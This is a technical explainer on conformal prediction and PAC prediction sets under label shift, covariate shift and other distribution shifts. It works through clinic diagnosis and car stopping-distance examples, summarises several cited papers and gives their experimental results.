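Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use these weights to compute the conformal threshold. The new patient's class is unknown, so the method tries each label in turn. It gives the new point the weight of that label, computes a threshold, and includes the label if its score is no larger than the threshold. With 10 ill and 90 healthy patients in calibration, the new point's share of the total weight is 3/103, or 2.9%, when the method tries "ill". This share exceeds α if α = 0.02, so the prediction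 set always includes "ill" and the classifier can't rule out illness for anyone by itself. If the weights are correct, coverage is at least 1 − α.

The clinic can estimate the weights without diagnosing any of the new patients. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for patients of each true class. Suppose that in calibration it flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Ill patients look the same as before, and so do healthy ones, so these rates carry over to the outbreak. The calibration frequencies and unknown weights must then satisfy

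0.08 · w(ill) + 0.18 · w(healthy) = share of new patients flagged
0.02 · w(ill) + 0.72 · w(healthy) = share of new patients not flagged.

The 0.08, for example, is the share of calibration patients who were ill (10%) times the share of those ill patients that the classifier flagged (80%). If the classifier flags 38% of the new patients, the solution is w(ill) = 3 and w(healthy) = 0.78, so 30% of the new patients are ill. With more classes, the calculation is the same but requires inverting a larger matrix.

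The classifier needn't be accurate, but its predictions must distinguish the classes. In the two-class case, any error in the flagged share is divided by the difference between the two flagging rates, here 0.6. With 1,000 new patients, the 95% margin on the share who are ill is about 5 percentage points, even if the clinic knows the flagging rates exactly. If the rates were 55% and 45%, the margin would be about 31 points. If they were equal, the matrix would have no inverse, and the clinic couldn't estimate the share. Every class present in deployment must also appear in calibration, so the method fails if a new disease appears.

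*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes several refinements, including using the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its single best guess and penalising weights far from 1. According to Podkopaev and Ramdas, a maximum-likelihood method often performs better in experiments. However, its theory requires the predicted probabilities to match the true ones, which is hard to guarantee.

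Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the correction on wine-quality data in three classes, changing the class shares from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage was well below target without a correction, close to it with the true weights, and slightly short of it with weights estimated from the confusion matrix. Their theorem for estimated weights guarantees coverage only as the amount of data goes to infinity. For a finite sample, the total variation argument applies again, so if the clinic's estimate of the share who are ill is off by 5 points, the error rate could exceed α by as much as 5 points.

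The clinic can avoid the weights by calibrating each class separately. A new ill patient is exchangeable with the ill patients in the calibration set, however common the illness has become. If the error rate is at most α in each class, it is at most α for any mix of classes. This guarantee is exact for finite samples, but it usually produces larger prediction sets. It also needs a lot of data, as separate calibration for icy journeys does. At α = 0.0001, the clinic needs 9,999 ill patients, or about 100,000 patients when 10% are ill. Weighting needs only about 30,000 patients, but its guarantee depends on knowing the share of ill patients to within about one in ten thousand. For very low error rates, separate calibration is the safer choice when there are only a few classes.

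### What unlabelled data can't show

Both corrections depend on correctly identifying the kind of shift. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. In an epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than before, so the covariate-shift assumption fails. In the clinic's calibration data, 31% of flagged patients and 2.7% of the others were ill. If the clinic treats the flag as its only input and wrongly assumes covariate shift, it will apply these percentages to the outbreak and estimate that 13% of its patients are ill. Under label shift, the same data imply 30%.

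The flagged share is 38% under both covariate shift and label shift, so collecting unlabelled data from more patients won't show which one occurred. More detailed inputs can sometimes rule out label shift, because under label shift the new inputs must be a mixture of the patterns already seen in each class. They can't rule out covariate shift, which allows any change in the inputs and restricts only how outcomes depend on them. Checking that restriction requires outcomes from deployment. Without them, engineers have to rely on what they know about causes. Covariate shift is more plausible when the inputs cause the outcome, as road surface and speed determine stopping distance, and label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

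Neither correction keeps the bound under concept shift. Suppose the harder tyres add 4 metres to every stop, and the car's interval extends 3 metres either side of its prediction. If the roads and speeds are the same as before, every importance weight is 1, so the weighted interval is identical to the old one and most stops will now end beyond it.

A missing input can have the same effect. If the car's sensors can't distinguish ice from a wet road, a rise in the share of icy roads changes the stopping distances that follow a given sensor reading. This would be covariate shift if the sensors could detect ice, but without that input it is concept shift. The car's own behaviour can also shift its inputs, which is covered in the section after next.

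In principle, weighting works for any shift if every outcome possible in deployment was also possible in calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a theorem that includes covariate shift and label shift as special cases, with weights equal to the joint ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y). For concept shift, this ratio includes the factor Q(y | x)/P(y | x), which engineers can't estimate without labelled examples from deployment. If they have enough of those, they can calibrate on them directly and don't need weights.

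## How do PAC bounds with importance weights work, and what do they cost in data?

The weighted conformal threshold keeps the error rate at α on average over all possible calibration samples. A manufacturer draws only one sample and installs the resulting threshold in every car. If that sample happens to contain unusually easy journeys, the threshold is too low across the whole fleet, and driving more journeys won't correct it. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that even without shift, a conformal threshold misses its target for about half of all large calibration samples. In the earlier example with 99 recorded stops and α = 10%, the chance of missing the target is 46%.

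An error budget needs a statement about the threshold actually in use. A PAC guarantee (probably approximately correct) provides one with two parameters. The error rate ε is the highest acceptable probability of a miss in deployment. The failure probability δ is the highest acceptable chance that the calibration sample yields a threshold with a worse error rate than ε:

P(error rate of the chosen threshold ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

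The risk ε applies to every journey, while the manufacturer takes the risk δ once, at calibration, and a failed calibration affects every car. Before calibration, the probability of a miss on any one journey is at most ε + δ.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose engineers fix a threshold in advance and its true error rate is θ. The number of errors in n independent calibration examples then follows a binomial distribution. If the engineers observe k errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of θ at which k or fewer errors would have probability δ:

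Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · θⁱ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

The true error rate exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. To choose a threshold, the engineers start high and lower it for as long as the bound stays at or below ε. The usual statistical correction for trying many thresholds on the same data is unnecessary here because lowering the threshold can only add errors. At some threshold, the true error rate is exactly ε. The search can go below that threshold only if the data contain too few errors there, which happens with probability at most δ. For the 99 stops, with ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this rule allows 4 errors, compared with 9 under the marginal rule, so the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 95th.

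The smallest usable sample is one with no errors at all. When the true rate is ε, the probability of seeing no errors in n examples is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the engineers need

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the bound needs n = 688 calibration examples, whereas the marginal guarantee needed only 99 at the same error rate. Dividing δ by ten raises n only to 917, but dividing ε by ten raises it to 6,905. With 688 examples, the threshold again can't be lower than the largest calibration score. Tolerating a single error takes 920 examples.

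### Turning calibration data into deployment data

The binomial argument assumes that the examples come from the distribution the car will encounter. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) restores that condition with rejection sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to draw from another. The algorithm needs the importance weight w(x) of each calibration input and an upper bound b on those weights.

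1. For each calibration example, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the example if the number is at most w(x)/b, and discard it otherwise.
3. Treat the survivors as deployment data and choose the threshold with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

An input x appears in the calibration data with probability P(x) and is kept with probability w(x)/b. The product is Q(x)/b, so the kept inputs follow exactly the deployment distribution. Under covariate shift, the distribution of outcomes for a given input is the same in calibration and deployment, so the kept outcomes also follow the deployment distribution.

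In the earlier example with 100 calibration journeys, the 10 icy ones each had weight 5.5 and the others 0.5. With b = 5.5, the algorithm keeps every icy journey and one in eleven of the rest, which leaves about 18 journeys, 10 of them icy. Even if these 18 include no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 5% is 15%.

The algorithm keeps n/b examples on average, so the amount of labelled data needed grows in proportion to the largest weight, b. Pournaderi's running example is a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of deployment, which gives it a weight of about 21. To keep 688 examples on average, engineers need 688 × 21, or roughly 14,500, labelled examples. The number kept varies, and a 95% chance of keeping at least 688 requires about 15,400. Only about seven of the 14,500 examples belong to the subgroup, and the algorithm discards 95% of the others so that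 those seven appear in the right proportion.

The guarantee is still an average over inputs, so an overall error rate of 1% allows errors on nearly every input in a subgroup of this size. A subgroup that matters for safety needs its own calibration.

A cruder method avoids the random draws. Since no weight exceeds b, the error rate in deployment is at most b times the error rate in calibration, so engineers can apply Clopper–Pearson to the original data with ε/b as the target. For b = 21, this requires 14,503 calibration examples with no errors, about as many as before. But the threshold must cover all 14,503 scores instead of 688, so the prediction sets can become very large.

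### Weights known only within intervals

The weights are usually estimated, so Park and colleagues also handle the case where engineers know only a lower and an upper limit for each weight. For a given threshold, raising the weight of an example it gets wrong can only raise the error bound, and raising the weight of one it gets right can only lower it. The algorithm therefore assumes the worst case by giving every error its upper weight and every correct example its lower weight, then proceeds as before. If the intervals all hold with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and the Clopper–Pearson step fails with probability at most δ₂, the total failure probability is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

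This treatment suits small error rates better than the additive bound for estimated weights in the previous section. If engineers know every weight to within 10%, the worst case multiplies a small error rate by about 1.22 (1.1/0.9), so 0.01% becomes 0.012%. The additive bound would allow up to 5 percentage points of extra error. But estimating the weight of a rare input to within 10% takes many examples of that input.

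To obtain the intervals, Park and colleagues train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and sort the inputs into ten bins by its output. They count the inputs of each kind in each bin and compute Clopper–Pearson intervals from the counts. To apply these intervals to individual inputs, they assume that the two distributions vary little within a bin. They set the parameter that describes this variation to 0.001 in their experiments and leave a rigorous way of estimating it to future work, so an engineer who uses these intervals has to justify the value some other way.

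### Tests on shifted images

Park and colleagues set ε to 10% and δ to 0.00001 and ran 100 trials on each shift. In one set of tests, they calibrated an image classifier with 345 classes on 50,000 pictures in six styles, then deployed it on a single style, such as sketches or infographics. In another, they calibrated on 20,000 ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, then deployed on images they had corrupted or altered with an adversarial attack. The table gives the average error rate and the average number of labels in a prediction set.

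| Deployment images | No correction | Weighted conformal | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling with weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13 labels | 11.6%, 19 labels | 9.7%, 28 labels | 7.8%, 40 labels |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36 labels | 11.4%, 165 labels | 8.5%, 203 labels | 7.8%, 216 labels |
| Corrupted photographs | 12.7%, 9 labels | 11.1%, 67 labels | 0%, 1,000 labels | 6.1%, 36 labels |
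| Adversarial photographs | 9.0%, 5.5 labels | 9.6%, 4.7 labels | 0%, 1,000 labels | 4.9%, 14 labels |

On average, the crude ε/b method and both versions of rejection sampling stayed within the limit on every shift, though the ε/b method often did so by returning every label. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, and here it used estimated weights, so its failures don't contradict its theory. On the photographs, rejection sampling with single estimated weights returned all 1,000 labels, probably because the estimates were badly calibrated.

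A valid prediction set can still be too large to be of much use. The underlying classifier got 71% of infographics wrong, and a set with 216 of 345 labels rules out little. The photograph tests also stretch the method's assumptions, because clean calibration data contain no corrupted images and weights computed on the raw images would be infinite. Park and colleagues first trained the network on unlabelled images from both sources so that both would produce similar internal features. The method then relies on covariate shift holding for those features. For the adversarial images, this training cut the classifier's error rate from 99.97% to 28%, but it required examples of the attack in advance.

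### PAC sets when class frequencies change

Under label shift, engineers can get weight intervals without assuming smoothness, because there is only one unknown weight per class. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park and colleagues (2023) start from the equations that link the classifier's confusion matrix to the share of deployment inputs the classifier assigns to each class. They compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every matrix entry and every share, then solve the equations for the weights by Gaussian elimination, using intervals in place of numbers. At each step, they combine the interval endpoints that give the lowest and highest possible results.

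For the clinic in the outbreak, the equations gave ill patients a weight of 3. Suppose the clinic knows each of the four matrix entries and the two shares to within half a percentage point, which takes tens of thousands of patients both before and during the outbreak. Eliminating one unknown puts the weight of healthy patients between 0.70 and 0.86. Substituting back puts the weight of ill patients between 2.55 and 3.50, so between 25.5% and 35% of the new patients are ill. The small errors in the six measurements have combined into a range of almost ten percentage points. The clinic can pass the intervals for the two weights to Park and colleagues' algorithm.

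With K classes there are K(K + 1) intervals, and Si and colleagues divide δ equally among them and the final calibration step. Ten classes need 110 intervals, so each gets less than a hundredth of δ. If the classifier is too inaccurate on some class, an interval in a denominator during the elimination may include zero, and the algorithm then stops without an answer.

Si and colleagues tested the method on two medical data sets, two image collections and a set of news articles. They created each shift by resampling, so the label-shift assumption held exactly. In one test, they used 42,000 labelled health records and raised the rarer class from 6% to 36.4%. In another, they raised one of ten image classes from 10% to 40%. The method met its PAC guarantee in every test, with δ = 0.0005. Its prediction sets were smaller than those of the ε/b method except when the shift was small and data were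 limited. When the image class rose only to 18.2%, the two methods gave sets of similar size, because the uncertainty in the weights was large compared with the shift. The targets were loose by safety standards, with ε between 5% and 30%.

### When nothing limits the weights

*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that better statistics can't remove the smoothness assumption for covariate shift when inputs and outcomes are continuous. If a method has labelled calibration data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and meets the PAC guarantee with ε and δ for every possible covariate shift, then almost any given outcome must appear in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − (ε + δ). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, a prediction set for stopping distance would include one kilometre at least 98.9% of the time.

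Qiu and colleagues settle for a guarantee that becomes exact only as the amount of data grows. They train one model for the weights, ŵ(x), and another for the probability ê(x) that a given threshold misses at input x. They then estimate the error rate in deployment as

average of ê(x) over deployment inputs + average of ŵ(x) · (error − ê(x)) over calibration examples,

where "error" is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The second term uses real outcomes to correct mistakes in ê, and it does so well when ŵ is accurate. Mistakes in the two models therefore multiply, and the estimate can be good even if neither model is. The method adds a margin for sampling error and picks a threshold whose upper limit is below ε.

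The confidence level may fall short of 1 − δ by an amount of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two models' errors. If both errors shrink like 1/√n, which is fast for flexible models, the bound on the shortfall shrinks like n^(−1/4). Reducing the bound tenfold then takes 10,000 times as much data, and its constant factor is unknown. Qiu and colleagues report that the method reached its target coverage in simulations and on data about HIV risk in South Africa. These results are useful evidence, but they don't supply a δ for an error budget.

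The form of the guarantee still matters for safety. Qiu and colleagues keep the error limit ε fixed and let the confidence level fall short of its target by a vanishing amount. They contrast this with methods that let the error rate exceed ε by a vanishing amount, which give smaller prediction sets but may often have a true error rate slightly above the limit.

### Keeping every calibration point

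Rejection sampling discards most of the data, so it is natural to ask for a PAC guarantee on the weighted conformal threshold, which uses every point. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

α + (√(2b · ln(4/δ)) + 2C) · √(b/n).

In experiments on four data sets, weighting also made coverage vary more from one calibration sample to the next. The formula gives the variation's dependence on b and n, but the size of its constant C is unknown. Even with C set to zero, the excess is 71 percentage points when b = 21, n = 14,448 and δ = 0.001.

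Pournaderi's 2026 paper replaces this with a bound that engineers can compute. It raises the target level of the weighted quantile from 1 − ε to 1 − ε + γ, where γ is a safety margin. Let q* be the score that deployment data exceed with probability ε. The chosen threshold's error rate exceeds ε only if the threshold falls below q*, which requires the weighted share of calibration scores below q* to reach 1 − ε + γ. The true share is at most 1 − ε, so the weighted share would have to overestimate it by at least γ. A standard inequality for averages of independent terms bounds the probability of such an overestimate, and γ is chosen to make that bound at most δ.

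The required margin depends mainly on the average weight among the fraction ε of deployment inputs with the largest weights. In Pournaderi's example with ε = 5%, that fraction contains the whole subgroup and about four times as many ordinary inputs, so the average is 5.2. This makes the calibration set effectively about 5 times smaller, whereas rejection sampling makes it 21 times smaller. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since Pournaderi also proves that any method using a single threshold must deviate from the target by an amount that grows with the average weight over all deployment inputs, which is 1.2 here.

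Almeida and colleagues' importance-weighted learn-then-test also uses every calibration point. It multiplies each calibration error by its weight, so that the average estimates the error rate in deployment. It then tests thresholds in order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first one where the data don't rule out an error rate above ε.

### What clipping costs

Engineers can reduce the influence of large weights by clipping them, which means lowering every weight above a chosen cap to that cap. The clipped weights describe a slightly different deployment distribution. The error rate under the true distribution can exceed the error rate under the clipped one by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, so engineers subtract that distance from ε and calibrate to what remains.

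In the example, a cap of 1 reduces the largest weight from 21 to about 1 and lowers the target from 5% to 4%. A cap of 5 still lowers the target by 0.8 percentage points. Pournaderi chooses the cap separately for each method, before looking at any outcomes. The table shows how much wider the prediction interval is in this example than a weighted interval without a safety margin, for ε = δ = 5%.

| Labelled examples | Weighted quantile | Rejection sampling | Learn-then-test | Weighted quantile, clipped | Rejection sampling, clipped |
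|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19.2% | 36.8% | 56.6% | 13.5% | 11.8% |
| 5,000 | 10.4% | 18.4% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| 20,000 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 7.6% |

Clipped rejection sampling does best with little data, and the weighted quantile does best with a lot of data when only a rare group has large weights. By Pournaderi's approximate rule for small ε, the weighted quantile should do better than unclipped rejection sampling when the average weight in the worst fraction ε is below 0.45b at δ = 5%, or below 0.69b at δ = 0.1%. Rejection sampling did better when large weights were common. With 2,000 examples and a largest weight of about 4, its intervals were 9.6% wider than the reference, compared with 13.1% for the weighted quantile. Clipped rejection sampling also gave the narrowest intervals on four real data sets with strong artificial shifts. Learn-then-test never gave the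 narrowest intervals in these comparisons, though Pournaderi didn't test the version that Almeida and colleagues prefer.

These results are for an error rate of 5%. At 1%, the subgroup fills the entire worst 1% of deployment, so the average weight there is 21 and the weighted quantile loses its advantage. With δ = 0.001, Pournaderi's basic formula requires about 29,000 labelled examples to give a finite threshold, twice as many as rejection sampling. A sharper inequality in the same paper lowers that number somewhat. Clipping at 1 doesn't help, because the one percentage point lost to clipping uses up the whole error rate. If a safety budget has a much smaller ε, engineers can clip only weights that affect an even smaller share of deployment.

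Rejection sampling gives two engineers with the same data different thresholds, because their random draws differ. Average widths don't show this variation. Pournaderi reran the procedure 300 times on one set of 5,000 examples from the rare-subgroup shift, and the true coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8% against a target of 95%. The guarantee allows for this variation, but only if each engineer draws once. Rerunning the procedure and keeping the narrowest interval would void the guarantee.

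The weighted quantile gives the same answer every time, but its margin depends on averages of the weights, which engineers must know or estimate. In a sample of 10,000 unlabelled inputs, half of which Pournaderi reserves for these estimates, only 2.5 on average belong to the subgroup. With 5,000 labelled examples, the extra width then rises from about 10% to 29%, and it takes a million unlabelled inputs to bring it down to 12%. Both methods also need a value for b, which engineers can't take from the largest weight in a sample because the sample may miss a rarer group with a larger weight.

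## What can be guaranteed when the form of the shift is unknown?

The corrections so far depend on engineers knowing what kind of shift has occurred. If road surfaces, tyres and driving habits all change at once, weights based only on the car's inputs or on class frequencies won't describe the shift. Engineers can still assume a limit on the size of the shift, restrict the part that the car itself causes, or adjust the threshold as errors come in.

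### Assuming a limit on the size of the shift

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) calibrates for every deployment distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. These distributions form a ball, and the distance is its radius. The method finds the highest error rate that any distribution in the ball could produce and raises the threshold until that rate meets the target.

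A shift only matters if it moves scores from below the threshold to above it. If the interval misses with probability e in calibration, the worst error rate among distributions within a given radius of the calibration distribution therefore depends only on e and the radius. The robust threshold is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, taken at a stricter level that depends on how engineers measure the distance between distributions.

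With a total variation radius ρ, the earlier bound on lost coverage gives a worst-case error rate of e + ρ. Engineers must therefore calibrate at α − ρ to keep the error rate at or below α. If ρ is at least α, this level is zero or negative, and the only safe prediction set contains every possible outcome.

Engineers can instead cap the likelihood ratio by assuming that no combination of input and outcome is more than B times as likely in deployment as in calibration. The worst case is then B · e, so they calibrate at α/B. The previous section used the same division for covariate shift, but a cap on the joint ratio covers shifts of any kind. With B = 21 and a 1% target, they calibrate at about 0.048%, which requires at least 2,099 points for a marginal guarantee. Lowering the target to 0.01% raises that minimum to 209,999.

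Cauchois and colleagues measure shift with f-divergences, a family of distances that includes the chi-squared divergence. This is the average of (w − 1)² over the calibration distribution, where w is the joint likelihood ratio. If the divergence is at most ρ, an error rate of e on the calibration distribution can rise to at most e + √(ρ · e · (1 − e)) in deployment. Meeting a small target error rate α therefore requires calibrating at roughly α²/ρ, so a target ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as much data.

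The table applies all three limits to the car whose share of icy journeys rises from 1% to 10%. In each row, the radius is just large enough to include that shift.

| Assumed limit | Calibration level for a 1% target | Points needed | Points needed for a 0.01% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.09 | None | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Chi-squared, 0.82 | 0.012% | About 8,400 | About 82 million |
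| Likelihood ratio, 10 | 0.1% | 999 | 99,999 |

The likelihood-ratio cap is the only one of the three that suits a small error budget, but only because it makes the strong assumption that anything impossible in calibration remains impossible in deployment. If the old tyres almost never produced a stop 4 metres longer than predicted and the new ones usually do, any modest B is too small. Engineers can allow for some novelty by assuming the cap holds for all but a share η of deployment. The error rate is then at most B · e + η, so η must be smaller than α.

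Underestimating the radius weakens the guarantee gradually. If the engineers assume B = 21 and the true ratio is 42, the guaranteed bound is 2% instead of the targeted 1%. Cauchois and colleagues prove a similar result for their f-divergences.

### Where the radius could come from

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from the calibration data, reasoning that future data could differ from today's as much as parts of today's data differ from the whole. Their algorithm picks a random direction in the space of inputs, such as "faster and colder", and finds the slab of inputs along it with the worst coverage among those that contain at least a fraction δ of the data. It repeats this for many directions, chooses a threshold that meets the coverage target in the worst slab for most of them, and computes the matching radius. A quicker version uses regression to find the direction in which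 scores rise fastest and checks only that one.

The researchers call this approach heuristic. In a simulation, they used 5,000 directions and δ = 1/3. Restricting the data to a third of its probability triples the weight of each remaining point, so the search covered only shifts with likelihood ratios up to 3. It wouldn't isolate icy journeys that make up 1% of the data. Their theorem also allows coverage in the worst slab to fall short by a constant times √(V · ln n/(δn)), where V measures the complexity of the family of slabs. With V = 10, δ = 1/3 and a million calibration points, the square root is about 2 percentage points, but they don't specify the constant.

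The method did help on real shifts. Other researchers had built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by closely following the original collection procedures. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a 95% target, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a 90% target. The robust method improved coverage with every way of estimating the radius, and its prediction sets weren't much larger.

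These results also show that a total variation radius can guarantee little. The error rate rose by 7 percentage points in one case and 10 in the other, even after a careful attempt to repeat the data collection. The distributions must therefore have been at least about 0.07 and 0.10 apart in total variation, which rules out any target below those figures. The likelihood ratios must have reached at least 2.4 and 2. Past shifts can only give lower limits like these, because unobserved parts of the distribution may have changed more and the next shift may be larger.

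In another experiment, Cauchois and colleagues set a chi-squared radius of 0.01 for nine regression data sets, roughly the median size of the artificial shifts they planned to apply. On five of the data sets, average coverage stayed above the 95% target even though the measured shifts, between 0.02 and 3.65, exceeded the radius. Those shifts weren't the worst possible for their size. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but engineers can't assume in a safety case that the next shift will be equally mild, and they don't usually know the median size of future shifts.

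Restricting how the system is used gives a more defensible radius. If 1% of calibration journeys were icy and the fleet operator never lets the share of icy journeys exceed 21%, icy journeys have a weight of at most 21. This only works for conditions that the operator records and controls. For other conditions, a monitor described in the next section may detect that the radius was too small.

### When the system chooses its own inputs

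Designers have more control over shifts that their own system causes. Suppose the car's route planner uses the recorded stops to favour roads where the car stopped well. The stopping distance on a given road hasn't changed, but the choice of roads now depends on the calibration data. Weighted conformal prediction doesn't allow for this, because its proof assumes the deployment distribution is independent of the calibration sample.

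Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, study this problem under the name feedback covariate shift. They credit Fannjiang and colleagues with solving the case of a single round of choices in 2022. The solution again imagines shuffling the n + 1 points and asking which one came last. Point i's weight becomes

wᵢ = Q(xᵢ; all the other points)/P(xᵢ),

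where the numerator is the probability that the planner would have chosen xᵢ if the other n points had been its data. The designers can compute this if the planner chooses at random with known probabilities, and if they also know how the original roads were sampled.

Over several rounds, each choice depends on all the earlier ones. The exact calculation then sums the probabilities of every order in which the data could have arrived, which means about 40 million orders for just 11 points. Prinster and colleagues prove that this calculation gives valid coverage for any joint distribution with a probability density. They derive practical algorithms for feedback covariate shift and report that these maintained coverage in simulated protein design and active-learning tasks where leading alternatives failed.

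If the relation between input and outcome stays fixed, the resulting α applies to each prediction when the system makes it, so it can go into an error budget.

### A shift budget for controller updates

A controller can invalidate its own calibration even when nobody else reacts to it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a machine whose state x changes at a rate f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u). Here u is the control input, f̂ is the engineers' model and ε is its unknown error. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The controller must choose u so that

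∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ · r,

where γ is a positive constant and r is a margin for model error. If the model error stays below r throughout a run that starts in the safe region, the machine never leaves that region. A control Lyapunov function works in a similar way, but makes the machine settle towards a target state.

Setting r from recorded runs can fail, even with a conformal threshold that uses the largest model error in each run as its nonconformity score. Changing r changes the controller, which changes the states the machine visits and the errors that occur there. In one constructed example, the safe region is x ≥ 0, and the model predicts that a positive u raises x when it actually lowers x. All the calibration runs use u = −0.3, which happens to be safe, and the 90% quantile of the model error is about 1.34. A controller with that margin pushes u above 0.8 to keep x from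 falling, and every run leaves the safe region within 1.2 time units.

The proposed solution limits how much each update can raise the model error. Suppose that, from any starting state, switching from the current controller to the next raises the score by at most M. If q is the conformal threshold under the current controller, then q + M is a valid threshold for the next. The shift budget M is measured in the same units as the score, so it widens the safety margin and leaves α unchanged. A total variation radius would instead use up part of α.

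To find M, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how sensitive a trajectory is to a change of controller. A small change in u moves the state slightly, which changes later control inputs and moves the state further. If the margin changes from r to r′, the score changes by at most κ|r′ − r|, where κ combines this growth with the sensitivity of the control input to r. After episode j, the next margin is the smallest one that satisfies

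rⱼ₊₁ ≥ qⱼ + κ|rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ|.

For κ below 1, the solution is

- rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ − κrⱼ)/(1 − κ) if qⱼ ≥ rⱼ,
- rⱼ₊₁ = (qⱼ + κrⱼ)/(1 + κ) if qⱼ < rⱼ.

For example, suppose the current margin is 2, the new threshold is 1.5 and κ = 0.3. The next margin is then 2.1/1.3, or about 1.62. The extra 0.12 above the threshold covers the error that the update might cause.

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles. They collected 200 calibration runs in each of 20 episodes, with α = 10%, δ = 5% and κ = 0.3. The table shows the results for 500 test runs in the final episode.

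| How the margin was set | Final margin | Runs with model error within the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no shift budget | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with shift budget | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the last method met the 90% target for model error. But all three margins prevented every collision, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift budget made the robot safer. Even 500 runs without a collision only establish, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 0.6%.

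In a quadcopter simulation, more caution increased model errors because the aircraft kept stopping sharply and its model left out damping. A margin calibrated once left the aircraft stuck among the obstacles, while the iterative method found a smaller margin that let it pass through safely.

The weakest part of the guarantee is κ. The formula for trajectory sensitivity contains the factor e^(ΛT), where T is the length of a run and Λ is the rate at which small differences grow. In the maze, the robot's basic steering rule alone makes Λ about 0.6 per second. Over a 12-second run the factor is at least about 1,300, which would put κ far above 1. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list κ = 0.3 as an experimental setting without deriving it from the formula. They suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, which adds another failure probability to the guarantee. Their proof that the margin converges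 also requires κ below 1/3, which excludes the values of 0.6 and 0.8 used for the quadcopter and an inverted pendulum.

Small values of α also require many runs. The method subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α before choosing the threshold to get a PAC guarantee. In the maze, this reduces α from 10% to 1.3%. With δ = 5%, a target of 0.01% would require about 150 million runs per update. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section instead could reduce this to about 30,000. Each update also has its own chance δ of a bad calibration sample. Over 20 updates at 5% each, these chances add up to 100%, so a guarantee for the whole sequence needs a much smaller δ per update.

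The shift budget covers only changes that come from updating the controller. The distribution of starting states and the physical system must stay the same. If the road turns icy, for example, ε changes and M doesn't account for it.

### Adapting after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take an approach that makes no assumption about the shift. Their method uses a separate error level αₜ for each prediction and updates it once the outcome is known:

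αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, α is the long-run target, and γ is now a step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger, while a success raises the level slightly.

The long-run bound follows from simple bookkeeping. When αₜ is zero or less, the set contains everything and can't miss, so the level rises. When αₜ is 1 or more, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T predictions cancels all the levels except the first and last, which gives

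|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α = α₁ = 1% and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 199/T, or about 2 percentage points after 10,000 predictions. The upper bound on misses is tighter because the level can't fall below −γ. There are at most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ misses, which is 103 in 10,000 predictions. This holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

The guarantee can hold even when every finite interval is wrong. Suppose the car's old calibration errors never exceeded 3.5 metres, and its new tyres make every stop differ from the prediction by 4 metres, so every finite interval misses. The first three misses lower αₜ from 0.01 to −0.00485, and the method then returns infinite intervals for about 100 stops while αₜ recovers. The next finite interval also misses and is followed by another 99 infinite ones. Over 10,000 stops the error rate is about 1%, as guaranteed,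 but if the primary controller acts only when the interval is finite, the interval is wrong every time that controller is in control. Adding the new stops to the calibration scores would soon make the intervals wide enough, but the long-run bound holds whether or not this is done.

The method also needs feedback on its errors. A car can measure its stopping distance after each stop, but a clinic may never learn that a patient it sent home was ill. If the clinic records such cases as successes, αₜ keeps rising while the true error rate goes up.

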